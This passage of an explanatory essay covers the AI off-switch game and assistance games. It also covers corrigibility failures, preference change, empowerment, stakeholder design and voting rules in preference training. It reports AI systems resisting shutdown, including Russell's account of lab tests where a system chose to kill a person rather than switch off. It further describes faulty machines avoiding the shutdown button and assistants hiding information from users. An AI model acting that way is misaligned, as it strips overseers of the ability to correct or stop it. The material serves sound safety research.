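Assume first that she is perfectly rational, so she allows the action when *u* is positive and stops it when *u* is negative. Waiting is then worth max(*u*, 0). For every possible *u*, max(*u*, 0) is at least as large as *u* and at least as large as 0. That remains true when the robot averages over its belief, so

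E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *u* could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the recruiter's software could send rejection letters to everyone near the bottom of the list. It estimates a probability of 0.6 that she has finished with these applicants and a probability of 0.4 that she still meant to read some of the applications. Sending the letters is worth +10 to her in the first case and −8 in the second, so sending them at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average. If the software asks first, she can say no in the second case, which makes that case worth 0 and the average 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The difference of 3.2 is the expected harm she can prevent by saying no.

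The advantage depends on how sure the software is:

| Probability that *u* is +10 | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to her | Advantage of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4.4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 0 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Asking is worth so little at 0.99 that the bother of reading the message could outweigh it, and at 1 it is worth nothing. If the software is certain and also thinks she might press the switch by mistake, it does better to bypass her, as a self-driving car would be right to bypass a toddler. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when people make mistakes, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

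The result also relies on the robot treating a press of the switch as evidence about *u*. When a rational person presses it, the robot can infer that the action was a bad idea. A random power cut from lightning would provide no evidence about *u*, so the robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is less useful to its owner when it is more uncertain about what the owner wants than the evidence warrants, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. But a robot with too little uncertainty is hard to correct, so the designer has to get the amount right. This is difficult for software that millions of different people will use.

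Today's chatbots may resist shutdown for another reason. In Sinha's interview *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, Russell said that models trained to imitate people appear to pick up the human desire to survive. He mentioned laboratory tests in which a system chose to kill a person rather than switch itself off. Such tests are weak evidence of what a system would do outside the laboratory. But if Russell is right about the cause, the off-switch result gives no protection, because it applies to a machine that pursues only the human's reward. In *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview published by ERR Novaator, he calls for a cryptographic shutdown code that a model can't crack or delete, which would work whatever the machine was trying to do.

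### AssistanceZero and the Minecraft houses

The best strategies for an assistance game are hard to compute, because the robot has to plan for everything it might come to believe. Malik and colleagues reduced the computation exponentially in 2018, but researchers were still studying games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues studied a game with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals.

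The game is based on Minecraft, in which players build things out of blocks. The human has the plan of a house, and the assistant has to help build the house without seeing the plan. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Both players gain a point for every correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for every wrong one.

The team first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that improves a strategy by trial and error. It failed because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers warn that such an assistant could have an incentive to stop the human from building so that it could do the work itself.

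AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. A single neural network predicts which actions look promising, how well the game is going, which block belongs in each place, and what the human will do next. A search procedure uses these predictions to play through possible futures and choose an action. This separates estimating the goal from acting on the estimate. The team thinks PPO failed because it had to learn both at once from a very noisy signal.

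Training takes far more games than people could play, so the assistant practised with a simulated human. The team built this from recordings of five people over 18 building sessions, combined with some planning so that it built at a realistic speed. They then compared three ways of training an assistant, using the same simulated human:

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
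|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next action, like code completion | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also preferred AssistanceZero to the imitation-trained assistant. Participants built a house once for practice, then built it four more times in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, it would remove the others of the same kind.

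This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, but the comparison was somewhat uneven. The imitation-trained assistant had only about nine sessions of expert help to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise with the simulated human and had access to the true score. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test full preference training, because raters would have had to judge single moves, such as whether a step to the left was better than a step up. The assistant also started with the scoring rule and the information that the human wanted a house, so it had to work out only which house, whereas an assistant advising people about their lives would have no such rule.

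### From building blocks to conversation

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the assistance game to assistants that work through language. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model list several things the user might mean and weight each by how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the answers a question might get and estimates how much better the assistant would do after hearing them. The assistant asks only if that improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and replying.

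In a test on planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied users' preferences at a rate of 56–59%, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR often correctly inferred that asking first was pointless. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at this, and asked fewer questions the more they reasoned. Language models simulated the users in these tests, and real users may answer less helpfully.

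In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a human and an assistant who play many rounds of an assistance game while the human's wishes keep changing. They found efficient learning methods that in the long run earn at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a standard assumption in computer science is false.

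That is a worst case, and many actual tasks should be easier. But the proof assumes that the human follows a particular learning method, and that the assistant finds out after every round how much its action was really worth. A company that has only clicks and thumbs-up ratings doesn't have that information.

### How it differs from preference training

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes preference training as a special case of the assistance game in which the human only supplies information about the reward. A rater compares two answers, and the trained chatbot then serves other people.

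Laidlaw and colleagues see two main problems with training chatbots on human ratings. A chatbot can score well by fooling the rater, and because raters judge one reply at a time, it has little reason to ask a question that would improve later replies. In an assistance game, the chatbot gains nothing by fooling the human, because its reward depends on what she wants, not on what she approves of. It also has reason to ask a question early in the conversation if the answer will improve later replies.

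Preference training can turn a 60–40 split among raters into flattery for almost everyone. An assistant in an assistance game would instead treat the split as a 60% chance that the recruiter who shouted at her colleague wants comfort. If the right kind of answer is worth 1 to her and the wrong kind 0, flattering her is worth 0.6 on average. Asking what she wants is worth 1 minus the inconvenience of the question, so the assistant should ask if that inconvenience is below 0.4. She asked whether she had been wrong, which should already shift the estimate towards advice.

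To train language models this way, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one model play a user with a hidden task while another, which knows the task, judges the whole conversation. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses a similar setup, with goals taken from real chatbot conversations. It warns that an assistant may adapt too closely to its simulated users and then do badly with real people.

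Using a judge brings back some of the original difficulty. A program can compare a finished Minecraft house with the plan, but in the recruiter's case somebody has to write down what she really wants before a model can judge whether she got it. The assistant may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of the user's. Programming is a more promising place to start than personal advice because hidden tests can check the result. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* avoids estimating detailed preferences by training a coding assistant to complete the obvious parts of a program and leave the programmer more choice about what comes next.

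### Its place among the other approaches

Human-compatible AI contributes most to how people's interests are learned. In ISO's design cycle the design team learns them, while in an assistance game the machine keeps learning them for as long as it is in use. It can learn as much from a correction in the third year as from one on the first day. The approach also gives the machine a reason to accept correction, whereas the other approaches rely on designers to provide a stop button and on somebody to press it in time. Human-compatible AI defines success as the reward under the true *θ*, although that is hard to measure outside a game.

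The model leaves open whose interests count. Its *θ* describes the preferences of whoever the designer treats as the human. If that is the recruiter, the assistant will learn her preferences, including any liking she has for people from her own university, and the applicants are not players in the game. Russell's first principle is broader, since it refers to human preferences in general. In an interview with ERR Novaator, he also says that an AI system that lacks knowledge should follow the interests of all humanity, not only those of one user. But once the game includes several people who want different things, somebody has to decide how to combine their rewards, and the three principles contain no rule for doing so.

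## Where the human-compatible design fails, and proposed repairs

Human-compatible AI has problems even when it serves only one person. The argument that a machine will accept correction from the recruiter assumes that she makes no mistakes, that the machine has the right model of her, that she knows everything relevant to the decision, and that her preferences stay the same. Researchers have dropped these assumptions one at a time. Much of this work comes from Berkeley, and Russell co-authored several of the papers.

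### When the person makes mistakes

In the off-switch example, the recruiter's software could send rejection letters at once, which was worth 2.8 on average, or ask her first, which was worth 6. The figure of 6 assumes that she always gives the right answer. Suppose instead that she gives the wrong one with probability *e*. If she has finished with the applications (probability 0.6), a wrong answer loses the 10 points. If she hasn't (probability 0.4), it lets through 8 points of harm. Asking is then worth

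0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 8 × *e* = 6 − 9.2*e*,

which is more than 2.8 only while *e* is below about 0.35.

So she can be wrong a third of the time and still be worth asking. But the acceptable error rate falls as the software's estimate becomes more certain. If it estimates a 0.9 probability that she has finished, asking her is worthwhile only if she is wrong less than about 8% of the time. At 0.99, the limit is below 1%.

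The kind of mistake matters too. A recruiter who approves every request without reading it lets through bad actions along with good ones. Asking her is worth 6 − 3.2 = 2.8, the same as not asking, so the software gains nothing by waiting for her, even though her off switch still works.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two kinds of robot that take a series of orders from a person. One obeys every order. The other treats the orders as evidence of what she wants and does what it estimates is best for her. The paper proves that if the person sometimes errs and the robot's model of her is correct, the best robot of the second kind serves her better than the obedient one. It can do so only by disobeying some orders, and it obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

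The advantage can disappear when the model is wrong. In simulations, a robot whose model left out something the person cared about obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Software that considers only qualifications and experience, for example, might treat the recruiter's choice of someone who can work weekends as a mistake and overrule it. A simulated robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

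Milli and colleagues therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few, and advise developers to err towards obedience for now. They also tested a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can account for them. If it can't, the robot keeps obeying. The trial period helped when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't.

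### When the machine's model is wrong

A trial period won't catch every fault. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a system that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's choices perfectly, passes the trial and then takes the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the system will never shut down when told to.

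In Carey's main example, there is a one-in-ten chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus in the machine's reward function. The machine can take a risky path or a safe one worth 1. The risky path is worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants, but the faulty machine calculates its value as 2 or 54. Since it calculates that the risky path is better whatever she wants, nothing she says, including an order to shut down, changes its choice. There is a 5% chance that the machine is faulty and the person would be harmed. This reduces the average reward by 2.5, which is more than the machine can add in all the other cases.

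Carey notes that a wrong prior, the machine's belief before it has any evidence, causes the same problem. Suppose the recruiter's software starts out 99% sure that she has finished with the applications, when 60% would be right. It also assumes, correctly, that she gives a wrong answer one time in twenty. It calculates that sending the letters is worth 9.82 and asking is worth about 9.40, so it sends them. With the correct prior, sending them is worth 2.8 and asking about 5.5. The off-switch theorem is still valid, but it applies only to a machine whose beliefs fit the evidence, and such a machine has less need of an off switch.

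The obvious repair is to program the machine to shut down when told, regardless of its calculations. In the sign-error example, this raises the expected result from a loss to a gain of 0.9. But a faulty machine will avoid situations in which the button is available if it can. Another repair is to reward the machine for shutting down, but a large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. If the reward only makes up for what the machine would lose by shutting down, it will avoid the button for even a trivial benefit.

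Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify. It should work even when the rest of the system is wrong, and the system should have no incentive to remove it. He thinks this is feasible but doesn't provide a design. Russell's later call for a cryptographic shutdown code has much the same purpose.

### When the machine has nothing left to learn

A machine that starts with sensible beliefs may also stop deferring once it has learned enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The machine defers because the person knows something about its goal that it doesn't. But it could do better by observing her until it has learned all it can, and then it would have no further reason to let her switch it off.

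Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the worry with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, so it has a reason to ask, but it has no doubt that it should make paperclips.

One reply is that a machine that has learned exactly what she wants no longer needs an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this reply in a footnote to "The Off-Switch Game". Another reply draws on Russell's advice to give every possible preference some probability. A machine that followed this advice would never be completely sure about the paperclips.

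The first reply works only if what the machine has learned is true, and a person's behaviour may not be enough to establish that. Lazarski and Fisac show that their example with the blocks is one case of a general problem: if every efficient step towards one goal is also efficient for another, even a perfectly efficient step can't make the robot sure of the first goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) summarises a deeper problem that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann found in 2018. The same behaviour fits both a person who pursues what she wants and a person who wants the opposite and always chooses wrongly, and preferring the simpler explanation doesn't rule out the second. Developers therefore have to build in some assumption about how people err, and if it is wrong, observing more behaviour won't correct it.

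Russell's advice is sound but hard to follow. Carey points out that reasoning about every possible set of values is intractable, so developers will have to take shortcuts. Also, if the machine gives a possibility only a tiny probability, it has only a tiny reason to ask about it.

Learning people's preferences can still be a good idea, but the incentive to defer can't serve as a backup for the learning, because the incentive tends to fail when the learning has failed. A designer who wants a backup needs something separate, such as Carey's module.

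### When the person and the machine see different things

In the original off-switch game, the recruiter knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that even a machine that shares her goals may do best to act without deferring to her.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant has a piece of code and knows which version it suits, but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

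| Her system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs the old code without asking, which loses 1 at worst, and asks only about the new code, which could crash her computer.

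If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could decide every case correctly, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove in general that when either side can report everything it has seen, the other can make all the decisions. A machine can always defer to a rational person who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it already knows everything the person does.

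Between those extremes, partial remedies can make the machine defer less often. This can happen when the person gets more information, the machine gets less, or the two gain a limited channel for messages. More information never lowers the value the two can achieve together, so in the model she has no reason to object. In practice, she can't easily tell whether a machine is bypassing her because it has better information or because it has gone wrong. The analysis also assumes that she is rational and that asking her has no drawbacks.

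An assistant's best choice may even be to hide information from the person it serves. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines cases in which the assistant chooses an action that gives the person less information than another action that is otherwise just as good. Sometimes the assistant can't state a fact it knows and can signal it only by hiding another.

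Hiding facts can also help the software learn the recruiter's preferences. It might hide parts of two applications so that one candidate stands out for experience and the other for qualifications, then record which she picks. Hiding facts may also improve her choice if she makes more mistakes when she sees everything.

Some of these reasons are easy to remove. If the recruiter can tell the software what she values, it doesn't need to test her. When the assistant hides facts as a signal, Emmons and colleagues prove that an equally good overall strategy always exists that hides nothing from a person who plays optimally. Ordinary users may not find that strategy natural to follow, though. The researchers avoid calling any of this deception, because a person who knows the assistant's strategy can still form accurate, though less certain, beliefs. People who use a commercial assistant seldom know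 its strategy, so they lack that protection.

### Preferences that the machine can change

An assistance game treats *θ*, the person's preferences, as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change and let the machine's actions affect how. A feed that learns from clicks as they come then maximises, roughly,

Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *R*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>; *θ*<sub>*t*</sub>),

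in which the person at each moment judges what happens at that moment. Nothing in the sum counts against changing *θ*.

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. Over three or more rounds, the system gets the highest total rating by showing him conspiracy theories every time. No strategy is best for both the earlier Bob, who would want to see none, and the later Bob, who would want to see them every time.

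Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose judgement the machine should follow, and found a fault in each:

| What the machine maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Each moment, as the person judges it then | The machine gains by making people easier to please |
| Everything, as the person judges it at the end | The person's earlier objections count for nothing |
| Everything, as the person judged it at the start | The machine holds people to wishes they have outgrown |
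| Everything, as the person would have judged it without the machine | The machine can't help people improve their preferences |
| Each moment, as the person judges it then, but without altering how preferences develop | The machine may be able to do almost nothing |
| Only the next moment | Clickbait still pays, and the machine can't plan |
| Everything, by one set of preferences that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
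| Only what leaves the person no worse off by any of their possible preferences | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The machine in the third row, which follows only the person's original wishes, can make that person unhappy, though it may look safest because it seems to have no reason to change them. Suppose Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The machine will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is unhappy.

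Carroll and colleagues think standard preference training resembles the second row, because raters judge a reply after reading it. That rule can reward flattery, since flattery influences raters before they give their rating.

The examples are small and use invented numbers, so they show which incentives are possible but not how strongly those incentives affect any product. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that people partly construct their preferences by interacting with such systems. If so, measuring how well a system satisfies expressed preferences can't show whether it respects people or has shaped what they want.

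Carroll and colleagues doubt that a perfect rule exists, but they don't think the problem is hopeless, because people help friends whose wishes change, mostly in acceptable ways, without a theory of how to do it.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop treating preferences as the target. They deny that one scale can represent everything a person values. The recruiter may have no fixed rate at which she would trade pay for time with her children, and if she has to choose, she will work out an answer from her reasons. Her preferences also depend on the setting, so she may want different things from software at work and at home.

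One proposed repair is for each AI system to follow norms suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A specialised tool would follow the standards of its task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. Hiring software would follow standards of fair hiring, even if the recruiter preferred people from her own university. A chatbot that followed the norms for a good adviser would tell her that she owed her colleague an apology. In both cases, the norms protect someone who is not a player in the recruiter's assistance game.

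Norms bring back some of the same difficulties. Developers still have to turn "fair hiring" into something a machine can follow, and the machine may misinterpret it. People disagree about norms, and those with power often write them, so the norms might serve applicants poorly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a research agenda, not a decisive argument. Even so, applicants can read and dispute a norm of fair hiring, which they can hardly do with a machine's estimate of one recruiter's wishes.

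A role could also include a duty to stop when told, which would apply even when the machine was certain that the order was a mistake. Developers would still have to make sure that the machine complied.

### Protecting options instead of guessing goals

The main alternative within AI research is to help people without working out what they want. A stranger can hold a door open without knowing where someone is going. Researchers call the corresponding quantity empowerment. As Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005, a person's empowerment in situation *s* is the largest possible mutual information between her actions, *A*, and the later state of the world, *S*′:

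empowerment(*s*) = max<sub>*p*(*a*)</sub> *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

Mutual information measures how much an observer's uncertainty about what happens next would fall if the observer learned her action. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions, *p*(*a*). If she can reliably bring about any of 8 outcomes, her empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits. If the machine blocks half of them, 4 outcomes remain and she has 2 bits. If chance alone decides the outcome, her empowerment is zero, however many outcomes are possible.

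This avoids several of the problems above. The machine needs no prior over her goals, so it can't have a wrong one, and it gains nothing by persuading her to want something easier. But it still needs a correct model of what her actions lead to.

The measure resembles Sen's idea of freedom, but it counts options regardless of whether they are worth having. A choice among eight brands of toothpaste scores 3 bits, the same as a choice among eight careers. An assistant that only kept options open might also be slow to help someone finish a task, since finishing usually closes off some options.

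Empowerment is too hard to compute exactly in complicated settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Vivek Myers and colleagues, 2024) uses an approximation to train assistants. The coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, described earlier, applies the same idea.

Much of this research considers one assistant and one user. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander, an affected person whom the assistant isn't trying to help. Their everyday example is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few meeting rooms, so the rest of the team can't meet.

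They tested this in simulations on a 5-by-5 grid of walls and movable boxes, where a user and a bystander each tried to reach changing goals. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under an assistant that acted at random. They measured empowerment three steps ahead, using the actions actually taken instead of taking the maximum. The table gives the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

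| What the assistant could do | Empowering the user | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, but those in the last two are too large for that. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The empowering assistant expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to interfere. An assistant could also do harm by doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because the user never needed that square.

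The definition counts any loss, however small, so the percentages don't show how much bystanders lost. The simulated bystanders also never adapted, whereas real ones would complain or find workarounds. But the result still gives reason to doubt that empowerment will make an assistant harmless. An assistant that serves the recruiter well could leave the applicants with less control over what happens to them.

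Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts where the bystander had lost out and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. They weighted the two people equally and acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to put first.

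## Stakeholder-centred AI: who has a say, and how views are combined

Stakeholder-centred design gives each group with a stake in a system a say in how it is designed, including whose interests come first. Designers have to identify these groups, find a way to hear from them, and combine their views into a single system.

### Finding the stakeholders

Friedman's value-sensitive design has a standard method for listing stakeholders. Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe it in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* as a cycle of conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Roughly, designers think through whom a technology affects and which values are at stake, study those people, and examine how well the technology supports the values. A University of Washington *Glossary* of the method separates direct stakeholders, who interact with the technology, from indirect stakeholders,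 who are affected by it but don't interact with it, much like the distinction between users and affected persons.

The Public Sphere Project's *value sensitive design* counts people as direct stakeholders if they interact with a technology or its output. An applicant who never deals with a hiring program is an indirect stakeholder, but if the program writes her rejection letter, she is also a direct one.

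The list of stakeholders soon grows. Chancellor (2022), in *Towards Practices for Human-Centered Machine Learning*, gives the example of face recognition at an airport. Designers usually think of the passenger whose face is scanned or the customs agent who reads the result, but the camera may also recognise somebody in the background. The system learned from other people's photographs, perhaps without their consent, and some travellers refuse to use it. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) reports a complaint that value-sensitive design brings in too many stakeholders to manage. If anyone can use a chatbot, its stakeholders may include everybody.

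A team that can't invite everybody needs some way to choose. The best-known account of how companies choose comes from management research. Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, propose three tests:

- **Power:** can the group impose its will on the company, by force, money or reputation?
- **Legitimacy:** does it have a valid claim on the company, such as a contract or a moral right?
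- **Urgency:** does the claim call for immediate attention?

They predict that managers will give a group low priority if it passes one test, moderate if it passes two and high if it passes all three. Suppose the hiring program has a fault. The software company's largest customer can cancel its contract, has a right to a working product and is in the middle of a recruitment drive, so it passes all three. A rejected applicant who is about to lose her home has a legitimate and urgent claim but no power, so she passes only two and will probably have to wait.

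This predicts how managers behave, but it is a poor guide to who deserves a hearing. A design team that used it to decide whom to consult would repeat the company's existing priorities. The tests are more useful for finding groups that have legitimate and urgent claims but no power, because a design process will leave them out unless someone makes an effort to include them. Mitchell and colleagues also give a reason to monitor powerful groups with no legitimate claim, which can disrupt a company so badly that it can't meet anyone else's claims.

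### A food charity's algorithm

Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the 1960s as a way to involve workers in planning their jobs and workplaces. In its full form, the people a technology will affect share control over its design. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) tried this with an algorithm for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh.

The charity collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Dispatchers decide who gets each donation, and on a busy day one dispatcher may handle more than 100. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. A fairer algorithm might send more food to poor areas, but donors tend to be in wealthier ones, so volunteers might have to drive farther.

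Lee and colleagues worked for a year with 23 participants from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each participant repeatedly chose between two possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and time since the last donation, and the researchers trained a model to predict that person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. The 15 who completed every session then compared the trained model with their own rules, and ten said the trained model represented them better.

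When a donation comes in, each participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings. A dispatcher sees the top 12, with the reasons for each, and makes the final decision.

The participants wanted some groups to have more say than others. On average they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Even the donors thought that donors should have the least. Participants favoured the staff because they thought the staff knew the whole operation. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15 votes in 100, while each of the eight participants from recipient organisations had three.

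The researchers then ran the algorithm on 1,760 real donations from 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers':

| Measure | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index: 0 is equal, 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
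| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The feared trade-off between need and distance didn't appear, at least in this simulation. But choosing recipients at random produced an even lower Gini index, 32, so some of the gain in equality probably came from breaking the dispatchers' habits. Lee and colleagues also didn't compare the stakeholders' algorithm with one designed by experts alone. Their results are good evidence that ordinary stakeholders can build a workable rule, but weaker evidence that stakeholder participation made the distribution better.

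Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned from taking part that many cared as much about need. Participants said the process made them trust the charity more, except for one volunteer, who trusted it less after seeing how little weight the staff gave to poverty and access to food.

The way the researchers asked about preferences also influenced the answers. One staff member favoured poor areas when she wrote general rules, but gave more weight to travel time when she chose between particular recipients. She settled on the model built from her choices, which she thought was closer to what mattered in practice. Someone who wanted an algorithm that favoured poor areas more could have got one by asking her only for general rules.

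The clients who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally know nothing about how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. These reasons are practical, but the clients had the most urgent claim and the least power to press it. Almost all the participants were white, which the researchers attribute to relying on volunteers, and they planned to recruit more widely.

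### Nine voters and three rules

The charity's algorithm combines rankings using the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it. A different rule can produce a different winner from the same votes. Suppose nine stakeholders vote on three simple policies for the charity: send each donation to the nearest organisation, send it to the neediest, or rotate among all the organisations.

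| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Nearest | Neediest | Rotation |
| 3 | Neediest | Rotation | Nearest |
| 2 | Rotation | Neediest | Nearest |

If only first choices count, "nearest" wins with four votes, against three and two for the alternatives. But five of the nine voters put it last, and it would lose 5–4 in a head-to-head vote against either alternative.

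With three options, the Borda rule gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third:

- Neediest: 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 12
- Nearest: 4 × 2 = 8
- Rotation: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7

Now "neediest" wins, and it also beats each of the others in a one-on-one vote. That seems a fairer reading of these ballots. If the two supporters of rotation had seen the first-choice result coming, they could also have reached this outcome by pretending that "neediest" was their favourite.

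The Borda rule also has a weakness, because voters can change the winner by misreporting their rankings. Suppose nine voters all rank rotation last, with five preferring neediest to nearest and four preferring nearest to neediest. Neediest wins by 14 points to 13. But if the four falsely rank neediest last, it drops to 10 points and nearest wins with 13, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

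Voting on each pair of options separately avoids that problem but can produce a circular ranking. For example, one voter might rank the options nearest, neediest, rotation; a second might rank them neediest, rotation, nearest; and a third might rank them rotation, nearest, neediest. Then nearest beats neediest, neediest beats rotation, and rotation beats nearest, each by 2–1.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the search for a perfect rule is hopeless. Suppose there are at least three options and two voters, and voters may rank the options however they like. No rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet all of these conditions:

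1. If every voter prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
2. The group's order of any two options depends only on how voters order those two.
3. No single voter's ranking always decides the outcome.

Counting first choices and the Borda rule both break the second condition, and voting on pairs fails to give a consistent ranking. Arrow's theorem still leaves a designer free to choose the rule whose failure does the least harm. *WeBuildAI* uses the Borda rule because it is fairly simple and works well when rankings are only rough estimates of what people want, such as a model's predictions of a volunteer's preferences. The theorem also applies only to rankings, which leave out how much more a voter likes one option than another.

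### The voting rule inside preference training

A chatbot developer who trains a model on many people's choices is also combining votes, knowingly or not. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard preference training combines these votes using the Borda rule.

For example, suppose the nine voters compare the charity's three options in pairs, as raters compare a chatbot's answers. Each voter compares each option with the other two, so each option appears in 18 comparisons. Neediest wins 12 of its comparisons, nearest 8 and rotation 7, which are also their Borda scores. A reward model trained on an equal number of comparisons for each pair ranks the options in that order.

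As in the flattery example, the order leaves out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American pupils apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from poorer families. If 80% of users find the information a small nuisance, worth −1, and the other 20% value it at +10, including it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average. But users reject it in four comparisons out of five, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

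More data wouldn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the average benefit, because they lack the necessary information. Asking people how strongly they feel might help the poorer pupils, but it could also let a small group with extreme views decide the outcome. Raters already have some reason to misreport, since they can sometimes shift the Borda result by ranking a strong rival to their favourite last.

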